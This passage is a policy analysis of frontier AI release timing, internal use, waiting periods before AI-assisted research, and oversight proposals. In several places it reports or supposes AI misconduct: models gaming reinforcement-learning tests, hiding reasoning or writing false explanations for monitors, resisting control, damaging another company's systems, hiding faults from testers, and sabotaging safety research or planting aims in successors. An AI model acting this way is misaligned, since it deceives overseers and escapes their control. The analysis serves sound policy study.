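The American state laws might not have helped either, because they define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. A breach with minor effects would qualify only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California lawmakers deliberately limited several categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the California Legislature analysis.

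Under the same definition, unauthorised access to model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government copied an unreleased model and used it quietly for research, the developer would apparently have no duty under this provision to tell California or New York. This gap is serious because officials would have the best chance of limiting the damage in the first days after a theft.

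Even a reportable incident might not reach the right government. California's law lists the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients of reports, but no foreign authorities. To learn of an incident like the Medicare breach, Australia would need its own reporting rule, an agreement with American officials, or a developer willing to notify it. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the US Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after it receives a report of a serious incident, according to Tech Policy Press. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and wants to go further, with mandatory reporting, powers to investigate and more visibility into internal use.

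Shorter deadlines would help only after a developer knows, or should know, that something has gone wrong. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can begin earlier, once the developer has learned enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That wording better suits a company whose staff notice warning signs without understanding them, as OpenAI's did in May. But if nobody is monitoring the agents, neither deadline starts to run. OpenAI's security alert came eight days after the Hugging Face break-in, by which time the victim had announced the attack.

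## How can the benefits and costs of waiting be compared?

Choosing a release date means judging whether another day of testing would prevent more harm than the delay would cause, with both measured on the same scale. Nobody has the data to do this properly for a real AI model, but a calculation with invented numbers can still show which facts matter most.

### A simple release rule

Suppose a developer finishes an AI model on day 0 and releases it on day T. Let H be the expected harm from an immediate release that testing and repair could have prevented. If each day of testing removes the same share of whatever harm remains, then on day T

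avoidable harm left = H·e^(−λT)

where λ is the speed of testing. With λ at 0.05, each day removes about 5% of the remaining harm, and half is gone after 14 days. Returns diminish because there is less left to remove each day.

Software engineers have used this curve for decades. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) sets out Goel and Okumoto's formula, in which a program starts with *a* faults and testers have found a(1 − e^(−bt)) of them by time *t*. The formula assumes that when staff see a failure, they immediately find and remove its cause. That is optimistic for jailbreaks, since AISI kept finding new ones after OpenAI had patched the old ones.

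Delay also has a cost. Let c0 be the harm from the first day without public access, and let c1 be the amount by which the daily harm grows as the developer's internal models improve. Day T then costs c0 + c1·T, and

total cost = H·e^(−λT) + c0·T + ½·c1·T²

The total is lowest when another day of testing removes exactly as much harm as another day of delay adds. Setting the derivative to zero gives the stopping rule:

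λH·e^(−λT) = c0 + c1·T

The left side falls over time and the right side rises, so they meet at most once. If λH is already below c0 on day 0, the developer should release immediately. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) reports that Goel and Okumoto found the same for ordinary software, where very high costs of testing or delay favour no testing.

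With the invented values H = 100, λ = 0.05, c0 = 0.5 and c1 = 0.02, testing on day 0 removes harm at a rate of 5 units a day, while delay adds only 0.5. The two rates are equal around day 30, at about 1.1 units a day.

| Release on day | Avoidable harm left | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 15 | 47 | 10 | 57 |
| 30 | 22 | 24 | 46 |
| 60 | 5 | 66 | 71 |
| 90 | 1 | 126 | 127 |

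A 90-day wait is worse than no wait, even though it removes nearly all the avoidable harm. The developer doesn't have to find the exact best day, because the total stays within 7% of its minimum from day 22 to day 40. If the daily cost grows twice as fast, with c1 at 0.04, the best day is earlier, at about day 24.

The best wait is longest when testing is neither very fast nor very slow. If testing is ten times faster, the best wait falls to about 9 days because the work is soon done. If it is ten times slower, the developer should release at once because waiting achieves too little. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, found the same pattern for the launch of AI far more capable than people. The longest delays made sense when safety work progressed fairly slowly but still fast enough to be worth waiting for.

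### Why slower development justifies longer testing

If the developer stops work on the successor while the public waits, the gap stays the same size and c1 falls to zero. That alone moves the best release date from day 30 to day 46. The starting cost may fall too, because staff no longer have exclusive use of the new model for AI research. With c0 at 0.2, the best date is

T = ln(λH/c0) ÷ λ = ln(25) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 64 days

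Each day of testing costs less than before, so it's worth testing for longer, even though the testing works no better. The total cost falls from 46 units to 17. This excludes the cost of the pause itself, such as the later arrival of the successor's benefits and rivals' gains relative to the developer. Pausing development is worthwhile only if those losses are less than the 29 units saved.

Bostrom instead favours reaching the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment. That pause resembles a holding period, but Bostrom simplifies the launch to a single event. This leaves out the growing cost that would arise if the finished AI spent the pause building its successor.

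For a pause in development, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, derives a similar rule:

value of a month = safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead − danger of standing still

Gan's worked example uses assumptions from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It assumes that AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Under these assumptions, a one-month pause at the start is well worth taking. By about month 16, a pause of the same length does more harm than good, because the existing AI is already dangerous and there is little future danger left to reduce. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause only prolongs people's exposure to the current AI.

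A pause can also delay progress by less than its own length. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause at the start delays the final milestone by only about five months, because the supply of chips keeps growing during the pause, which lets the developer work faster afterwards.

### Harm that testing cannot remove

Release will cause some harm however long the developer tests. For instance, a capable model may help fraudsters write better messages because their requests look like any other request for a letter. This harm, U, adds the same amount to the total whatever the release date, so it drops out of the derivative and does not change the stopping rule.

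Releasing the model can still be a mistake if U is large enough. Suppose the public would gain 200 units from having the model on day 0 instead of never. With the original numbers, release on day 30 is worth 200 − 46 − U. If U is 100, release gains 54 units, so the developer should release the model. If U is 180, release loses 26 units. Day 30 is still the least bad release date, but the developer should not release the model at all. A company could miss this if it considers only when its tests will be finished.

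The case for waiting is stronger when the harm would be irreversible and testing might reveal it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a fault that would eventually cause 500 units of harm, and another 30 days of testing would find such a fault half the time. If the developer publishes the weights, it can never recall them, so the extra testing prevents an average of 25 units of harm (10% × 50% × 500), slightly more than the 24 units lost to the first 30 days of delay in the table. If the developer instead runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it after 50 units of harm, the same testing prevents an average of only 2.5 units.

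Anthropic showed in June that it could take Fable 5 offline within days of launch. But withdrawing a model does not recover stolen data or stop an epidemic, so withdrawal is most useful when harm builds up slowly and someone notices it. For harm that a company can repair or pay for, liability may be a better tool than delay. Gans finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that liability outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios.

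Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault, and half of all faulty models hide their faults perfectly. With λ at 0.05, the chance of a fault falls to 13% after 30 days of testing without finding a fault, and to just under 12% after 60. It can never fall below 11%, because the models that hide their faults would pass the same test for any number of days. Under the stopping rule, this hidden danger counts like U and gives no reason to wait. Waiting makes sense only if the developer uses the time for a different kind of test, such as one that uses deeper access to the model's training.

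### Learning from a limited release

In the calculation so far, the developer learns only from testing, but it could also learn from partners in a limited release. If the partners raise λ from 0.05 to 0.08, the best date for full release moves from day 30 to day 26 and the total cost falls from 46 units to 32. The limited release is therefore worthwhile if the partners cause less than 14 units of harm before the full release.

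Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which requires wider use, from learning by waiting, which requires only time. Learning by doing risks spreading a dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw, while learning by waiting postpones the benefits. They propose a cap on how far a technology may expand in each period, which regulators adjust as evidence arrives. They prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case result when a regulator does not know what a company has privately learned or how much it cares about harm to others. Under such a cap, an AI model would go first to 50 partners, then to thousands of vetted users, and then to the public, with a chance to stop at each step.

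### Who has to wait

A single figure for the daily cost of delay doesn't show that a delay affects some people more than others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models one case in detail. A developer decides how many weeks to give only software defenders access to a new model, and then defenders and attackers race to patch or exploit the same flaws. Giving both sides the model at once leaves defenders little better off, because writing, testing and installing a patch takes more steps than using an exploit. For Claude Mythos Preview, the calculated best head start was 24 weeks with two flaws to fix and 12 weeks with one.

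The 24-week figure is probably too long. The calculation leaves out rival developers, yet OpenAI publicly released a model with comparable hacking ability about three months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. The calculation also assumes that every week of delay has the same cost. If the cost grew over time, the best head start would be shorter. Landolt and colleagues present their result as support for giving defenders early access, not as a precise duration, and the evidence better supports that more modest conclusion.

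Early access for defenders matters because withholding delays only people who cannot get a similar model elsewhere. One scenario in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. At those rates, 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute after a year, compared with 39% of the attackers, so withholding would delay defenders more. Amateur attackers are the exception, because they have few other ways to get such a model and would gain almost its full ability from a release.

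Commey compares hosted access, early access for defenders, open-weight release with safeguards, and open-weight release with few restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions, and how often each is best depends heavily on the range of values Commey allows.

### The comparison with drug approval

Drug regulators face a similar choice, and economists have better data on it. A regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work, so that patients suffer its side effects for nothing, or reject one that does, so that patients go without treatment. The first mistake is easier to see. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market think tank, argues that newspapers write about people harmed by a bad drug, while those who die for lack of a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". AI developers may face the same imbalance, because a jailbreak after launch makes headlines, but nobody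 can identify the hospital that would have fixed its software if it had got the model a month earlier.

US drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used data on the burden of disease to calculate the chance that would minimise the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which had no existing therapy, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, so the usual standard was far too strict. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was slightly too lax.

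In an earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain that the costs are harms to patients' health, not money, and include harm to people who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial. Other serious diseases also justified a looser standard, with a best level of 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for hypertensive heart disease.

For AI, this suggests that the amount of testing should depend on how much harm an ability could do. Holding help with spreadsheets to a standard strict enough for help with engineering viruses would delay it for little benefit. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 applied different standards within one model.

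The comparison with drug approval fails for the cost of waiting. A withheld AI model may work on its successor, whereas an unapproved drug stays in a laboratory or a trial while patients bear a fairly steady cost, so c1 is close to zero for the drug. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which a drug cannot do. The drug study compares approval with rejection, not with a few months' delay, so its percentages cannot be converted into a number of days for an AI model.

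### Learning before adopting a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may cause a disaster, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so the best policy is to start with the sectors where the possible damage is smallest and speed up adoption later.

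Their most surprising result is that faster improvement can justify slower adoption. If the damage grows with the technology's power, a faster-improving technology does more harm when something goes wrong. A short delay also matters less, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. In one example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

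This does not justify holding back an AI model for long. With the example's numbers, three months without a disaster would lower its probability only from 20% to 19.8%. People can learn something from decades without a disaster, but almost nothing from a few months. The model behind the example also leaves out the possibility that a company uses the technology privately while everyone else waits. In that case, part of the danger would continue during the delay, and the gap between the company and everyone else would grow.

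Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology, but they acknowledge that society might learn more about misuse and safe use from early use. Lifland's case for quick public release depends on that kind of learning, so the two arguments differ mainly over whether people learn more from use or from time. People clearly learn more about jailbreaks and over-strict filters from use. Learning about slow effects on schools or politics may require both use and time.

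The paper makes a stronger case against leaving the decision to companies. A firm that bears only part of the damage adopts too early. Landolt and colleagues add that a developer weighs its own cost of delay, so it may give defenders a shorter head start than is best for society. A developer can also wait too long, since it does not bear all the losses of customers and defenders who go without the model.

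### The missing measurements

Gan writes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Without that measurement, any value for λ is a guess. Even dated records of every fault that testers find would leave out the faults that a model hides.

The cost of delay is no better known. Landolt and colleagues could not base it on public data, so they tried a range of values and picked one for their main result. Outsiders have rough estimates of the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models, but nobody has shown how much harm results from an extra point on a capability index. Commey adds that a release review would need estimates of how soon attackers and defenders could each get a substitute, and how quickly chosen defenders would put a model to use.

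The largest uncertainty is H, the harm that testing could prevent. In the original example, the best wait is 30 days. If H is ten times larger, the best wait is about 66 days, and if H is ten times smaller, the developer should release at once. Disagreements about AI risk are nearly that wide. Gan cites a 75% chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project, a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100 from a forecasting group, and medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. These figures are for AI in general. For individual models, developers publish ratings such as "High" or "very low" rather than the numbers the formula needs.

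## Which rules have been proposed for release and internal use?

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Those models were far more powerful than anything on sale, and internal tests had shown they were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control.

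The sources blamed part of the problem on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. More capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. Monitoring had also become harder. Researchers used to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false explanation for the monitors. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how common this is.

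Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only, perhaps while selling narrower products in fields such as science and mathematics.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company's responsibility "starts in training" and covers its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In these statements, neither company commits to stop using a model for AI research if it considers the model too dangerous to release.

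### Keeping the best models inside the company

Under an internal-only policy, a chemist might get a tool that designs molecules but could not ask the general model behind it to break into a network. This would prevent much misuse and make it harder for competitors to copy the model by collecting its answers. But the developer would never release the general model, and its staff would still have access to it.

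Companies also have a commercial reason to like this policy. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. He said the company's Astra model was probably its biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available, and that it had let the team bring some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's impression, but it shows how a company could gain from a hold that it presents as caution.

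Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, made a related complaint in June that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier AI research while restricting other people's use of it for the same purpose (quoted in Willison, 2026). He argued that a company that has the best model and says AI should slow down should prevent its own staff from using it. Howard doesn't want a slowdown and would prefer to open the technology up, but any rule that restricts only customers has the weakness he describes, since the developer is free to carry on.

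### Mandatory tests and the power to block a model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that the US government regulate frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Until then, Anthropic had mainly supported laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei argued that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had made the danger clear enough to justify binding rules.

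Under the proposal, a qualified third party, either a government agency or a licensed private organisation, would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers arrive sooner. The government could block or deter a model's deployment only if the results showed an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas. The law would also need protections against political favouritism.

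The proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Axios also expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules that would lock in its own dominance. Large companies can afford testing more easily than small ones, but a threshold based on computing power would exempt most small developers.

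A more serious problem with the aircraft comparison is that an airliner without a certificate stays on the ground, whereas a developer can keep using an AI model internally even if it is not allowed to sell it. Loss of control and automated research are largely dangers of internal use, so a test before release could come after months of exposure to them.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would cover internal use as well as release. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and it would limit both the speed of recursive self-improvement and the overall pace of development. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. The government could block training, internal deployment, or release, but only through a defined administrative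 process. Anthropic had good reason to ask for such a process, because export controls had forced it to take Fable 5 offline in June.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports the power to block models but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped. Lifland would still rather have the government make these decisions than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

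Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress does. Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Lifland had earlier worried that liability would delay public release without restraining internal use, reasoning that internal use does no direct harm. The Hugging Face break-in weakens that argument, because models inside OpenAI damaged another company's systems. A developer that expects to pay for such damage has a reason to be careful before release too.

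### A waiting period before a model does AI research

In proposing a speed limit, Amodei notes that companies have used AI to improve AI for years. Models already help filter training data and speed up calculations on chips. But he considers full recursive self-improvement, without any human understanding or involvement, too dangerous for any company to attempt, and he wants a legal line somewhere before it.

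The proposed rule would set a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. It would apply only to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", and developers could still use those models for other work.

Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. In *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that safety and security work is exempt and that Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times saw the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

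The other steps are more demanding. Anthropic will extend its pretraining delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It has already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 others are now moving, including several of the company's most senior capabilities leads. Anthropic has also put its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters. All this came weeks after the company said AI was speeding up its research enough to meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

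Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimates for waiting periods assume that developers comply throughout the period of rapid automation.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
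| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days | 2 to 3 days |

The pretraining delay postpones dangerous AI so little because other research continues during it, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. This is compatible with Amodei's view that the delay is substantial, since six weeks may matter a lot to Anthropic's position in the race but very little to when dangerous AI arrives. The delay was also meant to secure the next model before it existed, which the forecast does not measure.

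The mathematician Olle Häggström was much harsher about the 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the present from an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop. If all progress halted during each wait, the total gain would be

6 × 14 = 84 days

The 84 days are three times Lifland's four weeks, mainly because Lifland's forecast lets research continue with the models already in service. Häggström calls even 84 days optimistic and objects that Amodei had better options, including giving up the project.

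Lifland views the offer more favorably, calling it "non-negligible". The short wait also gives Anthropic practice at keeping a new model out of its research, which may be the best reason for having one. Anthropic needs to know whether staff and automated systems can comply before it extends the period to 90 days.

### Public release before AI research

Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but would start it only when the model becomes available to the public and have it last at least 90 days. In Patel's example, Anthropic could not have used Mythos for AI research unless Fable was also available to the public.

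Patel expects this to help developers find alignment problems, show the public and governments what is coming, and stop the leading company from keeping too much power to itself. The rule would not force developers to release every model they train. They could take as long as they needed to build safeguards, and the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research.

Brinton proposes a simpler rule under which developers could use a model for internal AI research only once it was publicly released, with no further wait. Brinton admits that this would not slow development enough by itself, but considers it a clear policy that would let companies keep earning revenue and the United States keep its lead over China.

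In *Beware delaying public deployment*, Lifland recommends more generally that developers not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. Lifland is also wary of any regulation that delays release alone, and suspects that such policies may do more harm than good, but is far from confident about it.

These rules create different incentives. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on day 0 and needs 45 days to prepare safeguards for the public.

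| Rule | AI research may begin | If the developer never releases the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Day 60 to 90 | Day 60 to 90 |
| Public release first | Day 45 | Never |
| 90 days of public release first | Day 135 | Never |

Both release-first rules let the developer start AI research 30 days sooner if it cuts its work on safeguards from 45 days to 15, an incentive that a fixed wait doesn't create. Patel's rule could therefore lead a company in a close race to release a model before its safeguards are ready, even though Patel wants developers to take their time. Amodei's mandatory tests would reduce that danger by setting a minimum standard for release.

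Release-first rules have an advantage over a fixed wait, under which a company could keep every model secret and still use each one for research after three months. Patel and Brinton's proposal would make the company choose between keeping a model secret and using it to build the next one.

### A pause

Lifland writes that the AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. The United States would use the time to seek an agreement with China on a slowdown, pointing to its own pause as evidence of restraint. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race, while the United States tried to slow China down by other means.

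Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree most about how much time safety research needs. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that began the series, argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead over China.

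If the AI Futures Project is right, a slowdown within the United States can't be enough, and an international agreement is essential. The waiting period looks short even by Amodei's standard. Lifland forecasts that a 60- to 90-day wait would gain 3.5 to 5 months, less than half of the one to two years Amodei hoped for. The rest would have to come from longer waits or from limits on training and deployment.

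Häggström is among the supporters of SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), who think that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a newsletter post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) replies that the trailing companies would catch up and take more risks. Decker argues that careful monitoring and delays are expensive, so the companies willing to pay for them need to be ahead. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years.

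If the leading company is two months ahead and stops for good, a rival with the same resources would reach the next dangerous ability about two months later than the leader would have. Because this direct delay is so short, the case for stopping alone depends mostly on whether giving up billions of dollars in revenue would convince governments of the danger. It might do so where an essay could not, but nobody knows how likely that is, and a company can try it only once.

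### Comparing the proposals

The effects below are the most likely ones if developers obey each rule.

| Rule | Misuse by outsiders | Internal–public gap | Internal risk | Theft | Public awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Lower | Grows with each new model | No lower | Stolen model worth more | Lower |
| Tests and power to block release | Lower | Wider if internal use continues | Lower only if the power covers internal use | Lower if security rules work | Higher through testing, but not through use of blocked models |
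| Wait of 60 to 90 days before AI research | Little change | Grows more slowly | Lower for AI research | Little change | Little change |
| 90 days of public release before AI research | Higher if developers rush | Smaller | Lower for AI research | Stolen model worth less, but distillation easier | Higher |
| Only released models for AI research | Higher if developers rush | Smaller | Somewhat lower for AI research | Stolen model worth less, but distillation easier | Higher |
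| No delay to release unless internal work also slows | Higher at first, perhaps lower later | Smaller | Lower if developers choose to slow down | Stolen model worth less, but distillation easier | Higher |
| Pause in development | No new danger from stronger models | Stops growing | No new danger from stronger models | No stronger model to steal | More time to catch up |

A pause does well in every column because the table leaves out its costs, including delayed benefits and the risk that others continue development. Among the less drastic rules, mandatory testing and a release-first rule complement each other because testing discourages developers from rushing a weak model to the public, while the release requirement discourages them from keeping a strong one to themselves.

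None of the rules about timing makes a break-in less likely. A law would need to set security standards to do that, as Amodei's June proposal does.

### Is a model too dangerous for the public also too dangerous for AI research?

Patel thinks a company should not be able to declare that a model is too untrustworthy for customers and then have it develop the next generation. Patel compares this to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. The argument goes roughly like this:

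1. To release a model safely, a developer must be able to stop it from doing serious harm and to notice when it tries.
2. To let the model build its successor safely, the developer must be able to do all of that, and must also detect poisoned training data and hidden security holes.
3. A developer that cannot meet the standard for release therefore cannot meet the standard for AI research.

The second step is the weak one, because a public model has to withstand hostile users, whereas a model used for research has vetted users but may itself be untrustworthy. If a developer released a model that faithfully obeys every request, a terrorist could ask it for help with a pathogen. The same model could be safe in a research team, where engineers ask it for training code and it writes what they want.

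Suppose another model refuses every dangerous request but secretly tries to pass its own aims on to its successor. It might do little harm as a public chatbot, but it would be a terrible choice for AI research. So neither passing nor failing the test for public release proves whether a model is safe to use for research.

Anthropic's pause in November responded to the first kind of problem. Constantin reports that the company stopped releasing new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Classifiers that are too weak may let hostile customers get help with a cyberattack, but they provide little evidence about whether the model would sabotage a training run. The pause alone is therefore not evidence that Anthropic should stop using the models for research.

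Mills reported different fears. If a model hides its reasoning and resists control in tests, vetting its users does not help. A monitor that the model can fool will miss a poisoned dataset as easily as a customer's bioweapon project. In that case Patel is right, and research may well be the more dangerous use, because it gives the model access to its successor's training.

A regulator could require developers to explain why they are withholding a model, and base the rules for internal use on the reason. If the reason is misuse, vetted staff could keep using the model for research if there was separate evidence about its alignment. If the reason is that the company can't control or monitor the model, the law would also bar the company from using it for AI research. Companies would be tempted to describe every hold as a misuse problem, so an outside evaluator would have to see the test results.

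It is also doubtful that 90 days of public use would reveal much about how a model behaves in AI research. Patel would allow the public version to refuse such work, and if it did, customers would never see the model do the work that worries Patel most. *Model access for third parties* counts safeguards that restrict only outsiders as one cause of the access gap, alongside late release and no release at all. Customers would still notice general habits, such as cheating on long programming tasks, but somebody outside the company would need a version that does AI research to learn how the model behaves in that role.

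### What counts as a new model?

A waiting period needs a definition of which models it covers. Amodei's proposed law would cover models with significantly greater capabilities, and Anthropic's pledge covers each model that advances the frontier. But developers often improve their models in small steps.

If the law required a wait after any gain of three points on a capability index, a developer could make five updates of two points each and gain ten points without waiting. The law could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that completed a waiting period. The second update would then be four points ahead and trigger the rule.

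In forecasting the effect of the 60- to 90-day wait, Lifland assumes that it applies to every incremental improvement, but calls this assumption generous. If developers could avoid the wait by making small updates, the rule would delay full automation of AI research by less than the estimated two months.

Another problem is that Anthropic's 14 days begin after training, but its staff have used snapshots of a model during training. A company could let a late snapshot work on the successor for a month and then observe the full wait for the final version. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover snapshots too, but still count the wait from the final version so that it does not expire before training ends.

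Release-first rules, including Brinton's, are also unclear unless the law defines how similar the released model and the internal one must be. The public might get a version with strict filters and a low limit on computing time, while researchers run the same weights for days without filters.

### Is safety research exempt?

Anthropic's exemption for safety and security work is clearly useful because it lets the company use its best available model for that work. Parekh reports that Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding the security problems the company fixed during the pretraining delay.

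Safety research and capabilities research overlap. If engineers use a new model to teach its successor not to cheat on programming tests, the successor may become both safer and better at programming. Anthropic's pledge rules out research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so compliance depends on a project's purpose, which is harder to check than its results.

The exemption also lets a misaligned model do some of the work where sabotage would help it most. Anthropic has said that a model could do lasting damage by making a poor effort at safety research or by interfering with safety projects.

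A narrower exemption would allow research on the new model during the wait but restrict research done by it. Staff could test the model, study its internal workings and attack its safeguards. They could also use it to look for security flaws, because a person can confirm a flaw before anyone changes the code. They could not let it design the training of its successor, even if the project was labelled safety research. This would slow some useful safety work, but only during the wait.

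### How could outsiders check?

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. These are outside experts, such as staff from METR, with roughly the same access to a company as its employees have. Bank regulators similarly place supervisors inside some banks. Anthropic committed to the idea in September and has since begun working with such evaluators.

Evaluators could check a waiting period by comparing access records with lists of research projects. They might find, for instance, that a team working on the successor had called the new model 40,000 times on the ninth day. Restricted computing clusters help, since a model that runs in only a few places leaves fewer records to examine, but there are still a great many. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to figures that Liberty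 cites. Evaluators would need software to search the records and a way to be sure that nobody was running an unrecorded copy.

Outsiders can use public release dates to check part of a release-first rule, but they would need inside access to confirm that the company was not also using a secret model.

It is much harder to verify that a model is safe. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that people are discussing verification and auditing before the science can support them. Companies don't make standard claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may mean only that the model learned to do well on those benchmarks.

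Inspectors can establish as a fact whether a company used a model on a particular day, but deciding whether its safeguards are good enough requires judgement. Amodei's proposed law would require both kinds of check, since it would also block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as the Associated Press reported. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. A cap would slow harmless projects along with dangerous ones, but inspectors can count chips more reliably than they can measure alignment.

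### What if rivals or China do not comply?

A voluntary wait restrains only the company that adopts it. The day before Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin. A national law would put American companies under the same rule, so none would fall behind the others by obeying it. This is a good reason for Amodei to want legislation, though Häggström finds it indefensible to recommend a 60- to 90-day wait but adopt it only if competitors must do the same.

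Mowshowitz also objects more broadly to Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes that good practices at a leading company will spread to the others, which he calls a "race to the top". But to lead, Anthropic has to keep building stronger models, which encourages its competitors to build them too. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety practices far from adequate, so he thinks spreading them would not justify the faster development.

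An American law would not bind China. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 60- to 90-day wait delayed American companies by 3.5 to 5 months and Chinese companies not at all, it would use up between 30% and just over 80% of that lead. The lead could shrink by less, because Chinese developers have relied partly on copying American models, which would improve more slowly.

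Amodei would try to protect the lead with tighter export controls on chips while seeking international coordination. The two governments have taken a small step toward coordination with a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far easier to agree on than a limit on research, which would require each side to inspect some of the other's most valuable computers.

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* suggests that requiring American companies to give outsiders access to their internal models could slow them down without directly capping their pace of development. Competitors would benefit from each intermediate model a company built, so the company would gain less by automating its own research and might do less of it. Under such a rule, safety teams at other companies could also have examined the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

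This might reduce the gap, but it could also speed up development by giving companies that are behind better tools for their own research. Foreign developers could benefit too if access was broad. The incentive would also be weak for a company that expected to win with one final leap, because its competitors' access to the earlier models would hardly matter after that.

### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

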